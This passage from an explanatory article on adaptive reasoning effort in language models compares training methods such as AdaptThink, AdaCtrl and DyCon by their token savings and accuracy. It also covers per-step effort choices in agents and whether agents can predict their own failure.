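| Long only | 80.2% (4,507) | 83.7% (1,665) | 26.4% (11,881) |
| Free choice | 78.2% (2,810) | 78.1% (459) | 24.9% (10,716) |

On MATH500, letting the model choose its reasoning effort cut token use by 41% and accuracy by 1.4 points. On the easier GSM8K, it cut token use by 76%, but accuracy fell by 5 points, a meaningful loss on grade-school math.

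In the same coin-toss comparison, randomly splitting MATH500 questions between the Short-only and Long-only models, in a proportion that averages 2,810 tokens, would score about 75%. The trained model scored about 3 points more when it chose for itself. Its advantage was nearly 2 points on GSM8K, compared with a random split between the NoThink-only and Long-only models, and almost nothing on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. The trained model does recognize difficulty, but this improves accuracy only modestly.

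### Other ways to train the choice

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, gave the model a fixed bonus for skipping its reasoning. For example, if the bonus were worth 5 percentage points of accuracy, the model would learn to skip reasoning on problems where it would add less than 5 points. To keep the model from settling into always or never reasoning, they forced it to skip in half of all training attempts. On three math tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model's responses became 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

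Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a smaller benefit when they applied the same method to other models of similar size in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. It cut tokens by 38% and raised accuracy by 0.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and cut tokens by 40% with no change in accuracy at 7 billion. Their starting models and tests were different, and researchers promoting their own method have less reason to tune a competitor's. They also offer a useful explanation of collapse. If short correct answers get a higher reward than long correct ones, GRPO can give a long correct answer a below-average score, and training then discourages it. Their method adds its bonus for short correct answers after GRPO has computed the scores, so the bonus doesn't lower the scores of long correct answers.

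*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge a problem's difficulty by labeling it "Easy" or "Hard" before answering. During training, the model attempted each problem 16 times and earned a reward if its label matched its success rate on those attempts, so the right label could change from "Hard" to "Easy" as the model improved. It earned an extra reward for brevity only on problems it had labeled "Easy."

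Compared with a version trained without difficulty labels, AdaCtrl's responses were 91% shorter on GSM8K, 62% shorter on MATH500 and 10% to 12% shorter on the AIME exams, with similar or better accuracy. The 91% figure overstates the savings because the comparison model had learned from long R1 traces on every problem, including easy ones. Users can also set the label themselves, and forcing "Easy" on the AIME problems cut responses from about 16,000 tokens to 1,000.

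In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained only the single token that makes the choice, after fine-tuning the model on examples with and without reasoning. They estimated that this took about 2% of AdaptThink's training computation, but the results were much weaker. Qwen3-8B averaged 78.6% on three math tests when it always reasoned, and 62.0% after training, when it reasoned on 45% of the problems. A random mix of the original model's two modes with the same number of tokens would have scored about 67%. The model's confidence in its choice was also only weakly related to whether its answer was right.

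These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, except for one 32-billion-parameter model in the last study, which kept reasoning on nearly every question. Larger models may judge difficulty better, but the companies that sell adaptive thinking don't publish comparable tests.

### Deciding while working

A model that chooses its reasoning effort once, at the start, can base that choice only on the question. A model with adaptive thinking can also use what it has written so far, stopping when the problem turns out to be easy or continuing when a first approach fails.

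*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could predict the number of reasoning tokens from a Qwen model's activations on the question, before the model had written anything. The opening word also affects length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that traces on GSM8K that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First", and that the difference remained when the researchers chose the word themselves. These findings help explain how one token can work as a switch. But a model may use more or less reasoning than a question needs, and the length could be very predictable even in a model that habitually overthinks.

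A model's estimate of difficulty also changes as it reasons. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each step of hard math problems and asked them to rate what remained, from "almost solved" to missing a key insight. The average rating fell as the reasoning went on, with some ups and downs. The researchers then used 600 training problems to fit a formula that estimates how much reasoning is left, based on the activations at each step. On a new problem, software uses this estimate to adjust the probability of words that reopen a question, such as "Wait", making them less likely when the estimated difficulty is lower.

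On the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, this cut tokens by 16% to 39% across six sets of math-related problems, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The savings were smallest on AIME 2024, as expected for a hard exam. The method has the same weakness as the length classifier, because it learned "difficulty" from how long the model wrote. If the model kept checking a finished answer in the training examples, the formula would count those steps as difficult.

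Agents have more chances to adjust their effort because they act in steps and see the result of each one. *Ares* (2026) uses a separate model to choose low, medium or high effort before each step of a web-browsing agent's work, so a single task can use high effort to plan and low effort to click a button. Its instructions reserve high effort for steps that need careful reasoning or a complicated sequence of tools, and recommend low effort for straightforward steps with little risk.

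An agent's estimate of its chances of success does not automatically improve as it sees more of the task. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 500 software repairs and asked for a new estimate of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were clearly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

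*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains for this ability directly. At each step, the agent states its chance of completing the whole task, from 0 to 100. The training target is the final outcome, because a long task usually has many valid next steps and it is hard to say whether any one of them is correct. If the estimate fell reliably when the agent was stuck, the agent could use the drop as a signal to raise its effort, even on tasks with no external check.
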